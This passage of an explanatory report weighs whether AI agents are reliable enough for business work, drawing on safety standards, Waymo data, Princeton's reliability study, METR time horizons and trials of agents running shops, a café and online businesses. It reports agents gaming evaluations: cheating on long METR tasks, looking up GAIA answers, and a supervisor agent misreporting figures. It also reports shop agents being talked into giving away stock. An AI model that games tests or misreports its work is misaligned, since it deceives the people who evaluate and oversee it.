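|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

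The two columns are easy to confuse. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the SIL 4 target as a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000. For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 4 requires only a probability below one in 10,000, and one in 100,000 is the lower limit of the band.

If the table applies to an agent that pays invoices all day, the agent belongs in the right-hand column. The wholesaler's million-dollar error would happen about every ten months, or roughly once in 7,300 hours, which is about 14 times too often for even the lowest level. The standard is mainly about danger to people and the environment, although according to the scope published on the website of the British standards body BSI, engineers could also use it where a failure would have serious economic consequences.

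The levels also apply to the safety system, not to the process it protects. A chemical plant needs a reliable shutdown valve because the reaction may run out of control. The closest equivalent for the wholesaler would be a payment cap enforced by the bank. If the cap stopped 99% of million-dollar errors, it would cut their expected cost from $10 a payment to 10 cents. Engineers can also test a cap far more thoroughly than an agent, since the cap only compares two numbers.

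Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Airline fleets fly so many hours that meeting this target still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Similarly, one customer might accept an error that happens once in a million payments, but a vendor whose agent works for thousands of companies could see several such errors every week.

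Strict targets do not mean that anyone has measured such low failure rates. The aviation requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excluded software faults. Ladkin and Littlewood point out a similar oddity in IEC 61508, which sets a reliability target for each safety function but doesn't require engineers to show that the software meets it. Instead, the standard recommends methods for developing the software.

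### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, show why testing alone cannot confirm that flight software meets such targets. Suppose the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would not be enough to estimate the rate precisely.

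Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the worst faults tend to show up first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of several large systems, which found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

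Both papers conclude that testing can support modest claims about reliability but not extreme ones. Developers can add other evidence, such as a simple design, small changes from a trusted version, or a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini think combining such evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. This approach would help even less with a language model, which has no simple design to inspect and no complete specification of what counts as a good decision.

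Invoice payments, however, are easier to test adequately than flight control, because they are slow and don't need a failure rate near one in a billion. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time, and an invoice agent might qualify. If it takes a minute to process an old invoice, 100 copies could process 300,000 in about two days.

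Somebody must then check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take longer than running the test. A clerk who spent two minutes on each of the 300,000 payments would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Software could do most of the checking if the company already knows which old invoices it should have paid. But a test on old invoices would leave out how suppliers reply to the agent and how thieves adapt to its habits.

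An agent that runs a whole business has no such shortcut. A year of trading tests many of its most important decisions, such as whether to sign a lease, only once, and nobody can replay that year 300,000 times.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars are the best example of what large-scale testing can achieve. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

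*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found an improvement, though a smaller one. It counted crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

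The crash rate of human drivers was hard to measure. IIHS estimates that people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injuries, so Waymo adjusts its human injury figures for underreporting. The human rate also varies widely between cities. In Waymo's comparison, people in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

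Clerks' mistakes aren't publicly recorded the way car crashes are in police reports, and a national average would be a poor guide to any one company. The wholesaler would do better to have a second person recheck a random sample of its clerks' past payments. If it counted only the mistakes that suppliers had complained about, it would underestimate the clerks' error rate and could reject a good agent.

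Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths over 271 million miles would support only a rate below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, says this makes firm conclusions difficult because the technology may have changed since many of those miles were driven. Waymo replies that researchers often group versions together, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse.

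The comparison also covers only surface streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a closed construction area and another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents and began restoring it in late July after making corrections, but these did not fix the problem. So the cars could have an excellent record on city streets and still mishandle a situation they had rarely met there.

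A single company will never make 270 million payments, but a vendor could combine its customers' records. If 2,000 companies the size of the wholesaler used the same agent, they would make 300,000 payments in about half a day. The combined records would help estimate rare errors only if the companies gave the agent similar tools and permissions and counted failures the same way. The vendor would also have to publish the number of payments along with the number of errors. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other driverless car companies reported their crashes but not their miles.

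## Whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable

If agents become more reliable as they become more capable, a company that can't yet trust one with its payments only has to wait for a better model. Otherwise, a better model may do more kinds of work but still fail without warning. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that reliability lagged well behind accuracy. More encouraging measurements come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. They suggest that agents are improving about as fast when they must succeed 80 per cent of the time as when they must succeed only half the time.

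### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton group looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four recurring concerns. Engineers want a system to behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with changed conditions (robustness), give warning when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited harm when it fails (safety). The group turned these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

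| Dimension | Measure | What the testers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools break, divided by the normal success rate |
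| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and field names change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
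| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where there are any |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is not included. If it made up a quarter of the total, a fall in an agent's safety score from 1.00 to 0.90 would lower the total by only 0.025, and a small gain in consistency could hide it.

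### How the tests worked

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, from simple lookups to problems that require browsing the web, reading files and combining several tools. In τ-bench, an agent plays an airline's customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds, so τ-bench is closer than GAIA to handling a company's money. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

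Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the testers turned off the randomness in its text generation, so any remaining differences between attempts came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also had another model reword each instruction in five ways, made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

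### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)², the formula introduced earlier. A task an agent solves in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one it fails all five times scores 1. An agent can therefore earn a high score by failing consistently, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Running each task only five times also makes agents look slightly more consistent than they are. An agent that would succeed at a task 80 per cent of the time in the long run will sometimes pass or fail all five attempts by luck, and its average consistency score on that task would be about 0.49 instead of 0.36. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula replaced an earlier version that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, a mistake that four readers pointed out.

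Two other measures show how much consistency matters. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to the creators of τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is almost exactly 100 per cent, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works. The furniture maker needs pass^k, because each payment to its timber supplier has to be right the first time.

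Pass^k also distinguishes between the furniture maker's two agents, which each handle 90 per cent of invoices correctly. The agent that fails only on foreign currency has an average pass^8 of 90 per cent, while the one that fails at random has a pass^8 of 43 per cent. The dashboard shows a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

### Whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong

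An agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if it reports which answers it is less confident in. Calibration measures whether its reported confidence matches its success rate on average. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on each of 100 invoices should handle about 80 of them correctly. The testers sort answers into ten bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. An agent that reports 95 per cent confidence every time and succeeds 75 per cent of the time scores 0.80.

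Discrimination measures whether an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The testers pair each success with each failure and count how often the agent was more confident in the success. Princeton's *Methodology* counts ties as half, so an agent whose confidence carries no information scores 0.5.

An agent can have perfect calibration and useless discrimination. Suppose one handles 180 of the furniture maker's 200 monthly invoices correctly and reports 90 per cent confidence in all of them. Its calibration score is 1, but its confidence reports don't help the clerk find the 20 it got wrong. If she has time to check only 20 invoices and picks them at random, she will find about two mistakes. If the agent had perfect discrimination, she could check the 20 invoices with the lowest confidence and find all 20 mistakes.

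### What improved and what barely did

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other causes. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

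Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably in recent models, but outcome consistency improved little. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Severe violations were rare, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models on τ-bench, which should worry a company thinking of letting agents handle its payments.

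Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The dashboard's top-ranked agent kept 84 per cent of its normal success rate after rewording, and the lowest figure for any agent was 76 per cent. A furniture maker that tests an agent with one carefully written instruction could get worse results when an employee phrases the same request differently.

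Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

The dashboard's current scores allow a comparison between its least and most accurate agents:

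| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The most accurate agent's discrimination is barely better than chance, so a company would learn almost nothing from asking it which answers to check. The agent's consistency of 0.85 means that two runs of the same task have different outcomes about 9 per cent of the time. The least accurate agent scores nearly as well on consistency because it fails most tasks every time.

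The study's scores also show that more capable agents are more reliable, which complicates its headline. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. But reliability rises by only about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy.

Even that increase may come partly from how the score is calculated. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is only partly independent of it. An agent that claimed complete confidence in every answer would have a Brier score equal to its success rate, so the score would rise as the agent got more answers right, even if it became no better at recognizing which answers were wrong. Its calibration score would rise in the same way. Predictability, which is the Brier score, accounts for about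 four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the two agents in the table. Without it, the evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy would look stronger.

The rise in accuracy still matters to a company. An agent that fails 20 per cent of the time costs much less in mistakes than one that fails 83 per cent of the time, if the mistakes are equally serious. The Princeton scores mainly show how much supervision the remaining failures will need.

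### Longer tasks at a stricter standard

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. Both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

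Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026, which include no model released after April. The figures for GPT-5, an older model, are from tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
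| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both horizons grew about seven and a half times, so the stricter 80 per cent horizon seems to have kept pace with the other. The estimates are rough, because the 80 per cent horizon for Mythos could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two tests. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

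This is the best evidence that reliability improves with capability, but it also shows how long a company might have to wait. Metavert puts the doubling time for horizons at about 129 days. If the ratio stays near 5.6, the best agent would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80 per cent of the time in ten or eleven months. If METR's curve kept the same shape up to 99 per cent, reaching that level would take nearly three years, and the 99 per cent horizon for Mythos would be only about three and a half minutes.

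METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for such an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

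The overall trend is more robust than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to finish the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make an individual horizon off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

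### Why both results can be true

METR's 80 per cent horizon is based on a success rate, so it is a poor measure of whether an agent gets consistent results on the same task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's horizon could grow because it solves more tasks on every attempt, or because it succeeds slightly more often on many tasks that it still sometimes fails. The furniture maker would need to do very different amounts of checking in these two cases.

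How often agents fail also depends on the work a company gives them. Matching and paying an ordinary timber invoice might take a clerk ten minutes, both this year and next. If agents' horizons keep growing, their failure rate on that job should fall. But a company that gives each new model longer and harder work could keep seeing the same failure rate, with more money at stake each time.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, because they have clear instructions and software can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were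 still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study, welcomed the more creative tests and said the shortfall did not surprise him.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-based horizons from another capability index, and he discusses the objection that some of the companies' research tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even if his ratios are ten times too high, a company would be unwise to treat METR's 3.1 hours as the amount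 of ordinary office work an agent can do unchecked.

Cheating makes the longest time horizons harder to trust. Metavert reports that a review of METR's tasks longer than eight hours found that at least 16 per cent of the runs counted as successes were illegitimate. METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 50 per cent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Similarly, an invoice agent that marked a bill as paid without paying it would look reliable to anyone who checked only the accounts.

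### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never makes mistakes is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that only perfect accuracy guarantees this reliability, so they disagree with people who conclude that developers should simply make agents more capable. They say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve.

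The consistency formula partly supports both sides. At 80 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a great deal to what accuracy shows about an agent. At 99 per cent accuracy, it can't fall below 0.96, so measuring it adds little. Some of the Princeton measures could therefore be unnecessary for a sufficiently capable agent doing a narrow, easy job, but the agent would still need a separate check for rare, very large losses.

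### Small tests, an AI judge and newer models

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. Neither set involves paying suppliers. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each set, and a different scaffold might have produced more reliable agents. According to the dashboard, the same agent's scores can differ greatly between GAIA and τ-bench, which supports Hsu and colleagues' argument for testing each deployment on its own job.

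The τ-bench sample is especially small for judging rare harm. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 in total, so by the rule of three, an agent that committed no severe violations in testing might still commit one in up to about 2.3 per cent of runs. That limit is too low, because five attempts at the same task are not independent.

On GAIA, agents could sometimes find the correct answers in a file they could access or on public websites, and some file names revealed which test they were taking. An agent that looks up the answers will seem both accurate and consistent. Princeton closed these loopholes for the final version of the study, and the general pattern remained.

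Using an AI judge mainly affects the safety results. An agent with a compliance score of 0.99 appears to break a rule in one task out of 100, but a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless task in 100 would give the same score to an agent that never broke any. A judge that missed violations would make a careless agent look safe. The possibility of such errors casts doubt on the improvement in compliance, one of the study's more encouraging findings. It matters much less for the findings on consistency, which depend on whether the agent completed the task.

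The models in the study are no longer the strongest available. Its newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the dashboard has no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the research organisation Epoch AI's capability index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This doesn't establish whether the newest models have become more consistent, because the result concerns the quality of their work, and a model could fall short in the same way every time.

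A company can test new models itself instead of waiting for Princeton to do it. The furniture maker could run a new model five times on each of last month's 200 invoices, with the payment system disconnected, and count how often the results differ. It could then have a clerk reword the instructions and run the test again.

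## What happened when agents ran real businesses

The furniture maker can test an agent on last month's invoices, but that won't show whether it could run the whole company. Since early 2025, Anthropic, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, which experiments with autonomous agents, have tried to find out by giving agents businesses to run with real money and customers. Almost all the businesses lost money. The main exception is the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which mostly stopped losing money after Anthropic gave its agent newer models, better tools and procedures to follow.

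The agents had very different amounts of human help. In the shops and the café, people did the physical work and sometimes stepped in when the agent made bad decisions. In the online businesses, agents had a bank account and a computer and worked mostly alone for one to three days.

### The first month of Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes about a month of the shop's operation. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic staff. It could search the web. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

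The agent had an easier job than most shopkeepers. Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, so it never had to deal with a real supplier who delivered late or sent the wrong goods.

Even so, the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. The agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent to run an office vending business, but the company blamed many of the mistakes on the scaffold and expected better tools and instructions to fix them.

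By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its safety report. The company still charged the agents for help with ordering and restocking.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported in December that the office shop did much better in its second phase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic had made several changes along the way.

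| Change | What it involved | How much it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | Unclear, because so much else changed |
| Better tools | The agent could see what each item had cost, track customers and orders, browse websites and collect payment before ordering | A lot, according to Anthropic |
| Required checks | The agent had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request | Among the most useful changes |
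| Stronger instructions | Prompts discouraged unwise discounts | They reduced the problem |
| A merchandise agent | A second agent designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| A chief executive agent | A third agent set sales targets and ruled on financial requests | Little, and it may have done harm |

The most useful finding for other companies is the effect of the required checks. In the first phase, the agent often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date when it received a request. Once it had to research both, it quoted higher prices and longer, more realistic delivery times. A company could impose the same rule on its current agent without waiting for a better model.

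The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, shows why adding a supervisor may not help. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But it tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Anthropic thinks the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model.

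Some of the improvement may also have come from easier customers. Anthropic's staff had spent months trying to get discounts out of the agent, and many had grown tired of trying by the later part of the trial.

In this phase, the agent still could not spend the shop's money alone. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and intervened when customers led the agent into trouble. The agent, which achieved the best results of any trial so far, had authority only over prices and refunds.

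Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson gave a more flattering account in June 2026, telling Fortune that within six months the machine "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". Fortune described the trial as an agent running a business with no human input, which does not match Anthropic's account of 2025.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

When its own staff lost interest in tricking the agent, Anthropic invited Wall Street Journal reporters to try. The reporters tested the setups from both phases on a machine in their newsroom. According to Slashdot, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

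The newsroom result shows the limits of the second phase's gains. Anthropic had found its agent much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but many people in the newsroom did not. A business open to the public will have far fewer hostile customers, but it cannot choose its customers, and an agent that gives away one item in response to a persuasive story may give away many more.

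### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs then tried a shop with a street entrance. It signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and asked an agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there. For this, Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

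The shop opened in April 2026. According to an SFGATE reporter whose article Slashdot quotes, by September its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, and it had $60,000 left. That is an average loss of about $8,000 a month. Some of the money presumably went toward opening the shop, so later losses may be smaller. But at the same pace, the remaining money would run out in spring 2027, with about two years left on the lease.

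The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of Olipop soda, he had to order from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood by. Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops. It processed the sale after he corrected it, but the clerk could have done it faster.

Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and referring problems such as a broken tool or an uncertain strategy to "the Board". In one week, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule. The SFGATE reporter, however, thought people had to rubber-stamp its decisions. The clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes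 ignores an instruction to check something in the back because going there would leave the sales floor unattended.

An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and Carson sees only part of the work. Both accounts could be accurate if Luna handles suppliers and schedules while the staff deal with whatever happens in the shop.

### How the shop dismissed an employee

In August 2026, Andon Market fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. SFGATE also reported that the worker had left their post and charged snacks to the store's card. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* presented the case as the first time an AI had fired a human. Some advocates warned of "robo-bosses".

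The conversation logs, as Stan describes them, show that Luna was much less decisive. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and extra training but took no action under the contract. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended the dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

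The case shows that an agent can write a sensible rule and fail to apply it for months, even with the rule stored in its own notes. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, so the case gives little support to the fear that an AI manager would be ruthless.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and orders supplies, while human baristas make the coffee and serve customers. The budget started at a little over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that by May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The newspaper attributed much of the spending to one-time setup costs.

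Setup costs are a more likely explanation for most of the $16,000 than unnecessary supplies, though *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) puts more of the blame on the supplies. The agent did buy some strange things, but gloves, napkins and tinned tomatoes are cheap. If setup costs were the main cause, the café's finances should have improved once it had paid them.

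The Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona didn't make a profit because too few people came. In the first weeks, it attracted an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment*. By November it made fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days the agent cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. If customers still spent roughly $5 to $8 each, as they did early on, ten sales would bring in about $80 at most, which must also cover ingredients, rent and wages.

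The café needed little technical help from Andon Labs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (June 2026) reported that an Andon Labs employee who lived nearby looked after the till and the equipment but rarely had to visit. The baristas helped the agent much more, because they noticed when it ordered something useless and told it.

### Bottleneck Labs' agents with cash and a computer

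Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent, with no human staff, took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale. The agent had a Mac with administrator access, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs told it to grow the business as much as possible.

After a day, the app had 66 users instead of 61 and no new revenue. The agent's cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50, a drop equal to the $99.50 it spent on a campaign that paid people to test the app. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, presumably because it also counted the cost of running the model.

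The company then gave seven models $300 each, a Mac, a bank account, a payment service and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports that the agents' combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Their businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else.

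An agent that works around the clock can use hundreds of dollars of computing without selling anything. These costs could cancel out what a company saves by replacing a manager with an agent.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger contest that Andon Labs ran from 30 November 2026 on Pion, its platform for AI-run companies. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and launched five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agents could start other agents to help them.

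The contest had stricter rules than Bottleneck Labs' trials. Agents could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They were supposed to work without human help, though some asked for it.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. The losses below come from Andon Labs' published results for each business, and the revenue figures come from Faisal.

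| Model, in order of ranking | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Losses of individual businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $130 to $311 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and Astra came first because it spent the least. It still lost money on average, so a model that did nothing would have ranked higher. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that made steady sales. It took in $316 from four energy reports that builders need for permits, and $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programmes. The funeral business had the highest revenue of any business but also the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $840 of its $1,000.

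According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. "Close" overstates the result, since the businesses earned back only 23 cents of each dollar they spent. But Claude Fable 5.2 started five companies at once and got strangers to buy from four of them in just over three days, which few people could do.

### What the agents did well

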